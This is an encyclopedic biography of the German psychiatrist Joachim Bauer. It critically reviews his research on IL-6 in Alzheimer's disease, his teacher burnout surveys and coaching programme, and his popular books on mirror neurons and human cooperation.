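# Joachim Bauer: German psychiatrist, neuroscientist and popular science author

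## Medical training and research on inflammation and Alzheimer's disease

Joachim Bauer, born in Tübingen on 21 October 1951, is a German physician, neuroscientist and psychotherapist who spent most of his career at the University of Freiburg and now lives and works in Berlin. German readers know him mainly for his popular books on the brain and human relationships, several of them bestsellers. More recently he has written about artificial intelligence and digital life, beginning with *Realitätsverlust* ("Loss of Reality", 2023), in which he warns that virtual worlds and AI are displacing real human contact. His publishers present him as a neuroscientist as well as a doctor because of his laboratory work in the 1980s and 1990s, first on inflammation and then on Alzheimer's disease.

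### Training and career to 2000

In German academic medicine, a habilitation is a postdoctoral qualification that entitles a scholar to teach a subject at a university and be considered for a professorship. It applies to one subject, so a doctor who changes fields may need a second one. A senior physician (*Oberarzt*) is a trained specialist who supervises younger doctors and runs part of a clinic under its director. Psychosomatic medicine is a separate medical specialty in Germany. It treats illness in which mental and bodily causes interact, largely through psychotherapy. The University of Freiburg's curriculum vitae *Prof. Dr. Claas Lahmann* illustrates the usual career path. Lahmann, who has directed Freiburg's psychosomatic clinic since 2016, did four years of specialist training, including periods in internal medicine, neurology and psychiatry. He then worked as a senior physician in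 Munich until Freiburg appointed him full professor and director of the clinic.

According to a copy of an old Wikipedia article, *Joachim Bauer*, which gives the fullest dated account, Bauer received his medical doctorate at Freiburg in 1980. He first worked in anaesthesia and intensive care at the city's Loretto Hospital, then moved to the heart centre in Bad Krozingen. From 1982 to 1984 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Freiburg's Institute of Biochemistry, where he studied how the body regulates the genes for proteins involved in inflammation. He trained in internal medicine at the university hospital from 1984 to 1990 and ran a biochemical laboratory alongside his work on the wards. During this period, in 1988–89, he was a research associate in the biochemistry department of the Mount Sinai Medical Center in New York. He completed his first habilitation, in internal medicine, after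 his return.

Bauer had become interested in how the immune system and the brain affect each other, and he then moved to Freiburg's psychiatry department, where he completed a second specialist training and a second habilitation. He set up neurobiological laboratories and took charge of the outpatient clinic as a senior physician. In 2000 he moved to psychosomatic medicine.

Other records support the main points of an old Wikipedia text, which is a weak source for a biography. Globart Academy's *Joachim Bauer*, a speaker's biography, lists specialist qualifications and habilitations in both internal medicine and psychiatry, and mentions research at Mount Sinai. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves. The German Research Foundation (DFG) register of funded projects is better evidence of the laboratory work. Its entry, *Professor Dr. Joachim Bauer*, lists him as head of a completed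 project on how cytokines, the immune system's messenger proteins, act on nerve cells.

The evidence supports calling Bauer a professor of psychoneuroimmunology, the study of how mind, nervous system and immune system act on one another, but it does not establish whether he held a full chair. The Wikipedia copy says that he became "chaired professor for psychoneuroimmunology" in 1992. IxTheo's *Bauer, Joachim 1951-*, a library authority record, confirms the subject but gives no rank, and it cites Wikipedia. The holder of a chair in German university medicine normally directs a clinic or an institute, as Lahmann does, but Bauer went on working as a senior physician. That suggests, but does not prove, that his professorship was below a full chair. University Medical Center Freiburg's *How we become who we are* (2019), a lecture announcement, calls him professor emeritus, but German universities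 use that title too loosely for it to show that he held a chair.

### The 1991 paper

In Alzheimer's disease, tangled fibres form inside nerve cells in the brain, and deposits called plaques form between the cells. The plaques consist mainly of amyloid-beta, a fragment of a much larger protein in the cell membrane, the amyloid precursor protein. Around 1990 biochemists established that healthy cells mostly cut this precursor in the middle of the amyloid-beta section, which prevents intact amyloid-beta from forming. The protease, or protein-cutting enzyme, that made this cut was still unknown. Blocking it would leave more of the precursor available for other cuts, including those that release amyloid-beta intact.

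Bauer's group had reason to look for a protease inhibitor in the brains of patients, and one candidate was alpha-2-macroglobulin, a protein that blocks a wide range of proteases. Bauer had worked on the biology of this protein since his time in biochemistry. Injury or infection triggers the acute-phase response, an early reaction in which levels of certain proteins rise sharply. Interleukin-6 (IL-6), a messenger protein of the immune system, helps trigger this response and can switch on the production of alpha-2-macroglobulin. The rat liver then makes large amounts of it. In humans, however, its blood level barely changes during inflammation, so it was far from obvious that human nerve cells would make it in response to IL-6. In 1991, the group found that a line of human nerve tumour cells did so when stimulated with IL-6.

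They could then test the hypothesis that when something inflames the brain, IL-6 appears and nerve cells respond by producing the inhibitor, which blocks the protective cut, so amyloid builds up.

Bauer and seven colleagues looked for this chain in patients and published their results in *FEBS Letters* the same year, with Bauer as first author. They used immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies with a visible label bind to a particular protein and show where it lies in a slice of tissue. They found both IL-6 and alpha-2-macroglobulin in the plaques in cortex from people who had died with Alzheimer's disease. A further paper in 1992 reported the two proteins in the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, as well as in the cortex.

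The 1991 paper described this as an "acute-phase state" of the cortex, meaning that the tissue appeared to be undergoing its own local acute-phase response with no injury or infection to explain it. Finding both proteins made this interpretation more persuasive, because IL-6 alone might have had no effect, whereas the presence of alpha-2-macroglobulin suggested that cells had responded to it. The last step remained hypothetical, since the staining showed an inhibitor next to the amyloid but could not show that it stopped any protease from cutting the precursor in a living brain.

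Dying nerve cells provoke inflammation, so the IL-6 might instead have appeared after the damage. Michael Hüll, Bauer and colleagues examined this possibility in a 1996 study by looking at which types of plaque contained IL-6. Diffuse plaques are loose patches of amyloid with no visible harm to the nerve fibres around them, while neuritic plaques contain swollen, degenerating fibres. If IL-6 were only a reaction to damage, it should collect in the neuritic plaques. In the patients' brains, the group found it in diffuse plaques significantly more often than would be expected if it were spread randomly across all plaque types.

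They concluded that IL-6 may appear before the fibres are damaged, and that immune mechanisms may help turn diffuse plaques into neuritic ones. This would also have helped explain why some old people die mentally sound with large amounts of amyloid in their brains, since something other than amyloid must determine who develops dementia. But the argument assumes that diffuse plaques are an earlier stage of neuritic ones. A post-mortem slice shows a single moment, so the order of events has to be inferred. The result also does not show that the disease begins with IL-6, because diffuse plaques already consist of amyloid.

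### Is IL-6 there, and does it do anything?

A year before the *FEBS Letters* paper, van Duijn, Hofman and Nagelkerken (1990) reported an apparently opposite result in *Serum levels of interleukin-6 are not elevated in patients with Alzheimer's disease*. They compared stored blood from 97 Dutch patients, all diagnosed by the age of 70, with blood from 79 people of similar age and sex who had no dementia. They measured IL-6 by the growth of cells that multiply only when it is present. The median was 8.6 units per millilitre in the patients and 8.4 in the controls, or 8.6 and 8.2 after they excluded people with rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises IL-6. More patients than controls had values above 13 units (11% against 5%), but chance could easily account for that difference in groups of this size. IL-6 did not rise with the severity of the dementia or the time since the first symptoms.

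The two results are compatible. Van Duijn and colleagues pointed out that IL-6 might be raised locally in the brain without showing in the blood, and they called for studies of autopsy tissue, which the Freiburg group later published.

A laboratory using another method supported the Freiburg finding. Wood, Wood and colleagues (1993), in *Cytokine indices in Alzheimer's temporal cortex*, measured the proteins chemically instead of staining them in place. They detected IL-6 in 14 of 16 samples from Alzheimer's patients but in only 2 of 14 from controls, and alpha-2-macroglobulin was also significantly higher in the patients. Not every inflammatory protein they measured was raised. Interleukin-1β, a related messenger, showed no difference, although earlier staining studies had found more of it in patients. The samples were small, and remained so in this field for a long time. A 2009 paper, *Replication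 by the Epistasis Project of the interaction between the genes*, surveyed the post-mortem studies and found that they generally reported more IL-6 in Alzheimer's brains, or a changed distribution of it, with one exception.

It is therefore reasonably certain that IL-6 is present in the diseased brain, but the evidence on whether it contributes to the disease is mixed.

The strongest evidence that IL-6 contributes to Alzheimer's disease comes from animals. In *Pro-inflammatory interleukin-6 signaling links cognitive impairments and peripheral metabolic alterations*, Lyra e Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) infused an antibody that neutralises IL-6 into the brains of mice with human Alzheimer's mutations, every other day for a total of four infusions. They tested memory by measuring whether the mice spent more time on a new object than on one they had already seen. Blocking IL-6 relieved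 the memory impairment, so IL-6 was causing some of the harm in these mice. The human data are correlational. In a sample of a few dozen people, those with more IL-6 in their blood did worse on cognitive tests. The paper's opening acknowledges that a causal link "remains to be established", but its ending describes IL-6 signalling as a key mechanism, which is a stronger claim than the human data support.

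By contrast, mice engineered to make both amyloid and extra IL-6 had fewer plaques, according to a 2017 review, *Glial contributions to neurodegeneration in tauopathies*, perhaps because IL-6 spurs the brain's immune cells to clear amyloid. In cultured nerve cells, however, IL-6 promoted the chemical change in the protein tau that is associated with tangles, so it may protect against plaques but worsen tangles.

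Genetic studies in people can help show whether high IL-6 contributes to Alzheimer's or results from it. The method, Mendelian randomisation, compares people who have inherited gene variants that raise or lower a substance throughout life. The disease cannot have altered these inherited variants, so if IL-6 promotes Alzheimer's, people with variants that raise it should get the disease more often. Tsui and Davis (2018), in *Systemic inflammation and causal risk for Alzheimer's dementia*, found no such effect and judged that their IL-6 analysis had enough statistical power to make the negative result informative. *Interleukin-6, CD8+ T cells, and Alzheimer’s disease* (March 2026) compares this result with the many observational studies that link high IL-6 to higher risk. In the paper's own genetic analysis, higher IL-6 was associated with lower risk. The researchers give reverse causation,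 in which the disease raises IL-6, as one possible explanation for the mismatch. They also warn that such variants capture inflammation in particular tissues poorly, so a local effect in the brain of the kind the Freiburg group had in mind remains possible.

IL-6 has thus not been established as a cause of Alzheimer's disease in humans, and the genetic evidence is somewhat against a causal role. The Wikipedia copy goes too far when it credits Bauer's group with discovering the "participation" of IL-6 in the origin of the disease. Scientific reviews have also overstated the evidence. *Brain interleukins and Alzheimer's disease* (2025), for example, cites the Freiburg plaque study for the claim that IL-6 takes part in early plaque formation, but the study said only that IL-6 may precede damage in plaques that already exist.

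Biochemists later identified ADAM10 as the main enzyme behind the protective cut. The theory that alpha-2-macroglobulin causes Alzheimer's by blocking that cut never became established, but researchers are still interested in the protein as a blood marker. *Bridging the barrier*, a 2025 review, reports that people with higher levels were more likely to develop cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's later, and links this to blood clotting and leaks in the blood-brain barrier.

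### The Organon prize and the question of stress

The German Society for Biological Psychiatry gave Bauer and Hüll its Organon research prize for this work, in 1996 according to biographical notes. The group could fairly claim the first detection of IL-6 in the plaques. The University of Freiburg overstated this in *Alzheimer-Krankheit*, an August 1997 press release that described the award as recent and the two men as the first to detect messengers of the immune system in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. In 1989, Van Duijn and colleagues had already referred to a report of interleukin-1 in patients.

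According to the press release, the Freiburg clinic also intended to treat patients with anti-inflammatory drugs, as several American centres were doing. In large trials over the following decade, common anti-inflammatory painkillers failed to slow the disease. These trials were a poor test of the Freiburg hypothesis in particular, since the drugs do not act directly on IL-6.

Bauer told the university's press office that people completely overestimated the role of genes in Alzheimer's. His group had found truly hereditary forms in only about 1% of patients, and a single case with a mutation in the gene presenilin-1. That figure is sound for mutations that cause the disease more or less by themselves, but it leaves out common variants that only raise the risk. Geneticists had identified the most important of these, APOE4, in 1993. In the same release, Bauer argued for treating patients as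 people under strain. He said many in the early stages felt deeply unsettled and withdrew from everyday life more than they needed to, while well-meaning relatives supervised them so closely that they became inactive. The group's early experience suggested that such patients could benefit surprisingly well from psychotherapeutic conversations.

His group combined the two interests by suggesting that long-lasting stress might contribute to Alzheimer's disease through IL-6. By 1994 other laboratories had shown that adrenaline raises IL-6 in the blood of rats, and that noradrenaline, which the brain releases under stress, makes astrocytes (supporting cells of the brain) produce it. Studies in people have also associated psychological stress with higher IL-6. The weakest step in the proposal is the one from IL-6 to the disease, for which later genetic studies give the least support. The proposal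 resembles Bauer's later popular claim that relationships steer our genes, because in both, a person's experience sets off a chemical signal that changes what cells do.

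## Psychosomatic medicine in Freiburg, studies of teachers, and the move to Berlin

In 2000 Bauer moved from psychiatry to Freiburg's department of psychosomatic medicine, where he was a professor and senior physician until 2017. He gave up laboratory work but kept the interest in stress he had shown in his Alzheimer's research, and used questionnaires to study work-related strain. In 2003 he and two colleagues published an article on burnout and restoring mental health at the workplace. Schoolteachers soon became the main subject of his research and of some of his popular books.

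In the 1990s, about half of the German teachers who retired did so early because of poor health, mostly mental health problems. By 2006 that share had fallen to 24%, still above the 17% among other public employees. The Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health funded a project called *Lange Lehren* ("teaching for longer"), and Bauer led the Freiburg part of it.

### The surveys of teachers

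In 2006 his group published a first, smaller survey of just over 400 teachers at *Gymnasien*, the academic secondary schools that lead to university. On a standard checklist of psychological and bodily symptoms, 30.8% of them scored above 60, compared with about 16% expected in the general population, whose average is 50. A fifth of the teachers scored above 70, which the group classed as severe.

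A second questionnaire, known by its German initials AVEM, sorts people by how they approach their work. Half the teachers (50.2%) fell into its two risk types, one tense and overcommitted, the other exhausted and resigned. Teachers of the second type, called the burnout type, reported more symptoms. Both types describe risky ways of coping, so the figure does not mean that half the teachers were ill. The teachers named destructive and aggressive behaviour by pupils as their greatest strain.

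For the larger survey, the group sent questionnaires to all 2,484 teachers at the *Gymnasien* and *Hauptschulen* of three school districts in south-western Germany. A *Hauptschule* is a secondary school whose leaving certificate does not qualify pupils for university. The 949 teachers who replied (38.2%) had an average age of 48.9, and 64% were women. They filled in three standard questionnaires:

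- The General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12) screens for mental health problems with twelve questions. About 30% of the teachers scored above its threshold.
- The Effort-Reward Imbalance questionnaire (ERI) divides the effort people put into their work by the reward they feel they get. Unterbrink, Hack and colleagues (2007), in *Burnout and effort-reward-imbalance in a sample of 949 German teachers*, found that 21.6% were above the critical value, with a higher proportion in *Hauptschulen*.
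- The Maslach Burnout Inventory measures emotional exhaustion, a cynical distance from the people one works for (depersonalisation), and the sense of achieving something. The German version adds a scale for excessive dedication.

The Maslach questionnaire has no cut-off score for burnout, so the survey gives no percentage for it. Unterbrink and colleagues could conclude only that symptoms were high compared with other studies of employees. The 30% figure refers to general mental strain. A positive screening result is also not a diagnosis, which requires an interview with a clinician.

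Bauer's group then looked for working conditions linked to poor health in *Parameters influencing health variables in a sample of 949 German teachers* (2008). They used stepwise regression, which removes the least useful predictors one at a time. Verbal insults by pupils were the strongest predictor of worse scores on all six measures: the four Maslach scales, the ERI and the GHQ. Such insults were common, with 42.6% of teachers reporting verbal hostility within a single year, while 4.4% reported threats of violence and 1.4% actual violence. Complaints by parents were linked to worse scores on five of the six measures. Praise from pupils or parents was linked to better scores. Class size, age and school type mattered less overall, although among teachers over 54, working in a *Hauptschule* predicted worse health on five measures.

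Support at work was linked most clearly to the balance of effort and reward. The best predictor of an imbalance was lack of support from the head teacher for men and from colleagues for women.

These links were modest. Together, the predictors explained 17% to 23% of the variation in the three main burnout scales and only 8.5% of the variation in general mental health. The paper's description of the correlation between hostility and health as "tight" is therefore too strong. As noted in the paper, stepwise regression can also make a factor look unimportant merely because it overlaps with another that stays in the model.

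A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once, cannot distinguish cause from effect. Insults may wear teachers down, but an exhausted teacher may also find it harder to keep order, or may remember a remark that a rested colleague would have forgotten. A badly run school could produce both the insults and the exhaustion. The 2008 paper acknowledges this limitation but assumes that hostility and support influence health to some extent. That assumption is plausible, but testing it would require a study that followed teachers over time.

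A survey of working teachers also misses those who have already retired because of illness, which may hide an effect of age. The 949 matched the area's teachers in age and sex, but perhaps not in health. The group cited earlier research suggesting that the most heavily burdened teachers tend not to return questionnaires, in which case the true figures would be worse. *How to Measure the Mental Health of Teachers?* found considerably more strain in a later German sample, but those teachers came from a prevention programme, so they may have been under more strain than most.

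### The coaching groups

In *Gesundheitsprophylaxe für Lehrkräfte* ("Preventive Health Care for Teachers"), Bauer, Unterbrink and Zimmermann (2007) published a manual for a programme they called the Freiburg model. The programme was based on the reasoning that if difficult relationships make teachers ill, teaching them to handle such relationships should protect their health.

A group has up to twelve teachers and meets about once a month, for ten sessions of at least 90 minutes. A doctor or psychologist with full psychotherapy training leads it. Head teachers have separate groups. The programme has five topics: how relationships affect health, teachers' attitudes to their own role, and relations with pupils, with parents and with colleagues. Each topic takes two sessions. In the first, the leader introduces the subject for 20 to 30 minutes, preferably as a fireside chat, because formal lectures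 tended to stifle discussion in earlier groups.

The second session follows the method of the Balint group, which the psychoanalyst Michael Balint developed for family doctors who wanted to understand their difficult patients. One teacher describes a troubling episode at school, such as a clash with a pupil, for 15 to 20 minutes. This teacher then moves to the second row and stays silent for about half an hour while the others imagine how each person in the episode might have felt. They are not meant to work out what happened or who was right. The leader steps in if anyone disparages the teacher. The teacher then rejoins the group, and they discuss the new ways of acting that have emerged.

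The manual connects this method to Bauer's broader ideas, stating that recognition activates the brain's motivation systems and that humiliation and lasting conflict activate its stress systems, with effects on gene regulation. It refers leaders unfamiliar with the subject to two of his popular books. The teacher surveys used only questionnaires and did not test any of this biology. The coaching could work just as well if the biological account were wrong.

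The manual also refers to a drastic rise in stress-related illness among teachers. One-off surveys cannot establish a trend, and early retirement due to ill health was falling at the time, although changes in pension rules may explain part of that fall.

### Does the coaching work?

The best evidence is a randomised trial, for which the group invited the same 2,484 teachers. The researchers assigned the 337 who were interested to either coaching (171) or a control group (166). Teachers who attended at least half the sessions became less exhausted and felt that they achieved more and were more appreciated at work. Their general mental health also improved. *Teacher Self-Efficacy and Mental Health* (von Muenchhausen, Braeunig and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that Bauer co-wrote, describes the reduction in mental strain as a medium-sized effect, which by the usual convention means about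 half a standard deviation.

The condition about attendance weakens this result. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but teachers who keep coming for months may be more motivated than those who drop out, or may already feel better, and the control group includes both kinds. The participants were volunteers, about one in seven of those invited. They knew they were receiving the coaching and rated their own health, and the team that designed the programme also tested it.

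The education ministry of Baden-Württemberg nevertheless acted on the results, and since 2012 it has offered the groups free of charge to all teachers at the state's public schools. In 2019, according to University Medical Center Freiburg's *First subject-specific groups in the "Teacher coaching groups* (2019), teachers could choose among 94 groups, including some for staff in special education or in classes for refugee and migrant children. By then the programme had been cut from ten sessions to six, on the grounds that five had been enough to produce a benefit in the trial. That reasoning relies on the comparison by attendance, which was the weakest part of the trial.

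Evaluations of the state-wide programme show larger improvements but provide much weaker evidence. *Factors influencing mental health improvements in school teachers* (Braeunig, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2018), on which Bauer was senior author, compared questionnaires from before and after the coaching. The share of teachers above the GHQ threshold fell from 49% to 22%. Those who improved had become better at distancing themselves from work and less willing to work to exhaustion.

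The study had no control group, however. People tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better some months later anyway. This effect, called regression to the mean, could also explain why the teachers who suffered most at the start appeared to benefit most, which the Freiburg group has presented as a finding about the programme. The analysis included only the 544 of 1,532 teachers who completed both questionnaires and attended nearly all the sessions. They had started out much like the rest, but that does not show how the others fared afterwards.

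von Muenchhausen and colleagues lost even more of their sample. Of 742 teachers who registered, 172 met the criteria. The researchers then removed one woman whose confidence in her own teaching had dropped sharply and whose health had worsened, arguing that the programme was proven to foster health and so the cause must lie elsewhere. One case in 172 hardly changes the numbers, but the reasoning is circular, because it takes for granted the benefit that an evaluation should test. Among the remaining 171, confidence in teaching rose moderately, but this was unrelated to changes in mental health.

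In one evaluation with a comparison group, the 314 participants improved more than teachers who received no coaching, but the groups were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the start.

The Freiburg clinic has continued this research without Bauer. Lütke Lanfer, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025), in *ONLINE vs. FACE-TO-FACE group coaching to promote teachers mental health*, compared 53 teachers who chose online groups with 51 who chose to meet in person. Both groups reported less distress afterwards, with no significant difference between them. But the 104 teachers came from an initial sample of 860, and nearly half of them had taken the course before.

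*Intervention Programs Targeting the Mental Health, Professional Burnout, and/or Wellbeing* (Beames, Spanos and colleagues, 2023), a review of programmes for teachers, excluded studies with no control or comparison group. That rule would exclude most of the Freiburg results after the first trial. The coaching probably helps teachers who attend regularly somewhat, but the fall from 49% to 22% is not a reliable measure of its effect. It is also unclear which part helps, since the programme combines teaching about stress, Balint work and relaxation exercises.

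### The "Muße" project

Bauer also took part in a DFG-funded collaborative research centre at Freiburg on *Muße*, German for leisure free of outside demands. According to an older Globart profile, *Joachim Bauer*, he was a project leader there from January 2013. The date fits the centre's first phase, when one project brought mindfulness training into schools. Mindfulness means paying deliberate attention to the present moment without judging it.

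A later project offered similar training to junior hospital doctors. Bauer's role in it is uncertain. The DFG register lists him and the psychologist Stefan Schmidt as project heads, but the University Medical Center Freiburg lists only Schmidt and Anja Göritz as managers. Bauer did not co-author the papers by Fendel, Aeschbach and colleagues (2021) or Aeschbach, Fendel and colleagues (2022). He seems to have formally co-led the project, while others ran the trial and reported it.

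The trial was better designed than the state-wide evaluations of the teacher coaching. The researchers aimed to recruit 150 doctors and assigned participants at random. One group took an eight-week course with a weekly session of two and a half hours and a day of silent practice, followed by a four-month maintenance phase. The control group received the course material to read. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the course from that of reading about mindfulness, but not from that of extra attention and company.

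Aeschbach and colleagues measured positive mental health, including satisfaction at work, rather than illness. They reported improvements on some measures, with small to large effects (0.25 to 0.88 standard deviations). The largest difference, 1.50, was in how far the doctors reached their goals. The team cautiously concluded that the course may improve "certain aspects" of doctors' positive mental health. *Enhancing wellbeing in medical practice*, a review of 19 papers on mindfulness for junior doctors, found inconsistent effects on burnout and stress.

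### Retirement and Berlin

Bauer retired from Freiburg in 2017. He has since been a guest professor at the International Psychoanalytic University Berlin (IPU), a private university, and has continued to practise as a doctor. He may already have had links with the IPU in 2015, when the Psychotherapeutenkammer Berlin, the city's professional chamber for psychotherapists, advertised for people to lead teacher groups on the Freiburg model and gave an IPU address for applications.

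Some online profiles are out of date. The older Globart profile still lists him as teaching at Freiburg, and the DFG register gives his address at the university hospital there. According to the newer biography from Globart Academy, he "now lives, teaches, and works in Berlin". Later biographical notes list the guest professorship and his medical practice as his current roles.

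## The bestsellers on mirror neurons, cooperation, school, work and self-control

Bauer began writing for the general public soon after he moved to psychosomatic medicine. His main popular books before 2023 are:

- *Das Gedächtnis des Körpers* ("The Body's Memory", 2002)
- *Warum ich fühle, was du fühlst* ("Why I Feel What You Feel", 2005)
- *Prinzip Menschlichkeit* ("The Principle of Humanity", 2006)
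- *Lob der Schule* ("In Praise of School", 2007)
- *Das kooperative Gen* ("The Cooperative Gene", 2008)
- *Schmerzgrenze* ("Pain Threshold", 2011)
- *Arbeit* ("Work", 2013)
- *Selbststeuerung* ("Self-Direction", 2015)
- *Wie wir werden, wer wir sind* ("How We Become Who We Are", 2019)
- *Fühlen, was die Welt fühlt* ("Feeling What the World Feels", 2020)
- *Das empathische Gen* ("The Empathic Gene", 2021)

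The publisher's note in Bauer's *Wie wir werden, wer wir sind* lists that book and five others as *Spiegel* bestsellers: *Warum ich fühle, was du fühlst* (2005), on mirror neurons, *Lob der Schule*, *Schmerzgrenze*, *Arbeit* and *Selbststeuerung*. The label refers to the news magazine's weekly bestseller list and does not indicate how many copies were sold. A library record shows that the mirror neuron book was in its eighth printing in 2006.

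The books share Bauer's idea that evolution has adapted humans for good relationships, and that relationships in turn shape the brain and the activity of genes. He means that experience changes how strongly cells use particular genes, not that it rewrites the DNA sequence.

That much is standard biology, and some of the best evidence that early care has such lasting effects comes from rats. In 2004 Michael Meaney's group in Montreal reported that pups whose mothers frequently licked them grew up with a more active gene for a stress-hormone receptor in the brain and calmer reactions to stress. Pups that the researchers swapped at birth took after the mother who raised them.

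The human evidence is much weaker. In *Das empathische Gen* (2021), Bauer relies on "social genomics", which looks for links between social life and gene activity. According to a Heidelberg lecture notice for the book, *Joachim Bauer*, striving for a meaningful, prosocial life has a favourable influence on genes relevant to health. A much-discussed study from 2013 found less activity in inflammation genes among people who felt their lives had meaning, but it had only 80 participants. Nicholas Brown and colleagues reanalysed it a year later and showed that its statistical method also produced "significant" results from random numbers.

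### Mirror neurons and empathy

In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's group at the University of Parma recorded the activity of single cells in the macaque premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements. The cells fired when a monkey reached for a piece of food. Some also fired when the monkey sat still and watched a person pick the food up. The group named these cells mirror neurons and later found that they made up about a tenth of the cells in the relevant frontal and parietal areas.

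Two further experiments suggested that the cells respond to more than the sight of a moving hand. In 2001 the Parma group hid the end of the reach behind a screen, and about half the mirror neurons they tested still fired, provided the monkey had seen an object behind it. In 2005 they recorded from 41 mirror neurons in the parietal lobe while an experimenter grasped something either to eat it or to put it in a cup. Fifteen cells fired strongly only for grasping to eat, and four only for grasping to place. They fired before the second half of the action began, so the group concluded that the cells help to predict what someone intends. But the monkeys could tell which action was coming by seeing whether a cup was there.

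Researchers can rarely record from single cells in people. Brain scans show that some regions become active both when people act and when they watch others act, but a region contains millions of cells, and the two tasks may use different ones. Direct evidence came in 2010, when Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded from single cells through electrodes that surgeons had implanted in 21 epilepsy patients. They found a small number of mirror cells, but the patients had no electrodes in the areas studied in monkeys.

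Bauer had already presented mirror neurons as the basis of everyday human understanding in *Warum ich fühle, was du fühlst* (2005). *Mirror Neurons and Body Psychotherapy* (Koemeda-Lutz, 2011), an admiring review, sets out his model. In this model, the visual cortex assembles a picture of the other person, and an area in the temporal lobe interprets their actions. Premotor cells then run the observer's own programme for the same action, while parietal cells supply a sense of how performing it would feel. The insula adds sensations from the inner organs, such as disgust, and Bauer describes mirror neurons in the cingulate cortex as cells for empathy and compassion.

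All this happens involuntarily and faster than thought, and a fragment of an action can trigger it. Bauer uses this to explain intuition, including the ability to sense from a glance what someone is about to do. He adds that slower, rational analysis has to supplement intuition, and that fear and stress make mirror neurons fire less.

Bauer also concludes that children who watch others store programmes for actions they may later perform, and that they need other people to mirror them. He calls this resonance, the way one person's feelings and actions evoke matching ones in another, and considers a minimum of it a biological need. Infants who go without care and attunement for long periods, he writes, develop more sensitive stress genes. He expects a therapist's empathic response to help heal such damage. In the same book he suggested calling mirroring and resonance the "law of gravity" of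 living systems, and he later placed this line at the beginning of *Wie wir werden, wer wir sind*.

Bauer's argument is weakest where it moves from actions to feelings. The Parma cells responded to grasping and tearing, and the recordings did not concern joy or grief. In *Der Beitrag der „Sozialen Neurowissenschaften“ zum Verständnis der Psyche* (2016), Bauer gives special importance to a "limbic mirror system" discovered by William Hutchison. Hutchison's group had recorded from the cingulate cortex of psychiatric patients during surgery in 1999 and found cells that responded to pain. They reported that one such cell also fired when the patient watched the examiner receive a pinprick, which is striking but very little evidence for a "system".

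Experiments on rats have since provided better support for Bauer's claim that distress is contagious. Christian Keysers's group found cells in the rat's cingulate cortex that fire both when the animal is in pain and when it witnesses another's pain. When the group deactivated the region, rats showed less distress when they saw another rat receive shocks. However, the method silenced the whole region and not just the mirror cells.

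Gregory Hickok, a cognitive scientist in California, attacked the wider theory in *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014). He argued that people cannot depend on their own motor programmes to understand actions, because they understand actions they cannot perform. Many people who lose their speech after a stroke can still follow what others say, and anyone can understand that a dog is barking. Hickok thinks the cells may help an animal choose its response to what it sees. In that case, they would fire after the animal has understood the action and would not explain how it understood.

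The British psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur argue that mirror neurons get their mirror properties from learning. A baby sees its own hand close each time it grasps, so the cells for grasping become linked to the sight of a closing hand. In a 2007 experiment with Vincent Walsh, they trained people to move the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the reverse. Afterwards, the sight of one finger moving prepared the muscles of the other. A few hours of practice had reversed the mirror effect, which would be surprising if the effect came from an inborn device for understanding others. In a 2022 review, Heyes and Catmur concluded that mirror neurons help people copy movements and tell similar ones apart, but found little evidence that they reveal intentions.

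Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia have replied that they never considered mirror neurons the only route to understanding. In their view, people can work out what a bird is doing, but they grasp a human action "from the inside" because they can perform it themselves. Defenders also point to experiments in which damage to motor areas, or a magnetic pulse that disrupts them, makes people worse at recognising actions. These are good arguments that mirror neurons play some role in perceiving actions, but they don't show that mirror neurons are the basis of compassion.

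Soukayna Bekkali, Peter Enticott and colleagues tested the link between mirror neurons and empathy in a meta-analysis. They found no reliable relation between mirror activity and the tendency to copy other people's expressions, and only weak evidence, from one frontal region, that it is linked to sharing their emotions.

Many others shared Bauer's enthusiasm for mirror neurons in 2005. The *New York Times* presented them as "cells that read minds", according to an article in the yearbook of Heidelberg's Marsilius-Kolleg, and the publisher of a 2008 book by Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia advertised the cells' key role in pity. Bauer's advice on children holds up fairly well against the criticism. Research on attachment supports the need for responsive care regardless of what mirror neurons do, and if Heyes is right that mirroring is learned, children's experiences with adults matter even more.

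### Cooperation, exclusion and violence

*Warum ich fühle, was du fühlst* dealt with how people understand one another, and *Prinzip Menschlichkeit* (2006) with what motivates them. Bauer wrote that the core of all human motivation is to find and give recognition, appreciation and affection. He based this claim on the brain's reward system, in which midbrain cells release dopamine, creating the drive to pursue something. Friendly attention activates this system, and the body's own opioids and the hormone oxytocin add to the effect.

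Bauer opposed the view that people are fighters by nature, which he thought could become self-fulfilling. A teacher who believes children are inclined to malice will treat them accordingly, and may get the behaviour he expects. Bauer was not claiming that people are good, and the preface to the 2008 paperback describes the chances of humanity wiping itself out as "not bad" and rising daily.

Later experiments confirmed that social approval is rewarding. In 2008 Keise Izuma and colleagues found that praise activated much the same part of the reward system in 19 volunteers as winning money did. But the system also responds to food and drugs, so its response to recognition cannot show that recognition is the core of motivation.

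If people want recognition above all, violence needs an explanation. Sigmund Freud proposed an innate drive towards destruction in 1920, and the zoologist Konrad Lorenz made the idea popular in 1963. Bauer rejects their view in the paperback of *Schmerzgrenze* (2013). He points out that the fish in Lorenz's own examples are defending their territory against intruders, which doesn't prove a lust to attack. Bauer argues that aggression, like fear, is a programme that needs a trigger, and remarks that nobody would propose a "fear drive".

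Bauer is less careful with history. In the first edition, he explained Freud's theory partly by Freud's loss of two sons in the First World War. None of Freud's sons died in the war, and the paperback says only that two of them fought and one was wounded.

Bauer argues that pain triggers aggression, and that the brain treats exclusion and humiliation as forms of pain. This is his "law of the pain threshold". A person can direct the resulting aggression at someone who had nothing to do with the injury, which is why it often looks senseless. In *Odrzucenie i samotność*, Mołodecka reads the theory as an argument against the pessimism about human nature that she finds dominant in the social sciences.

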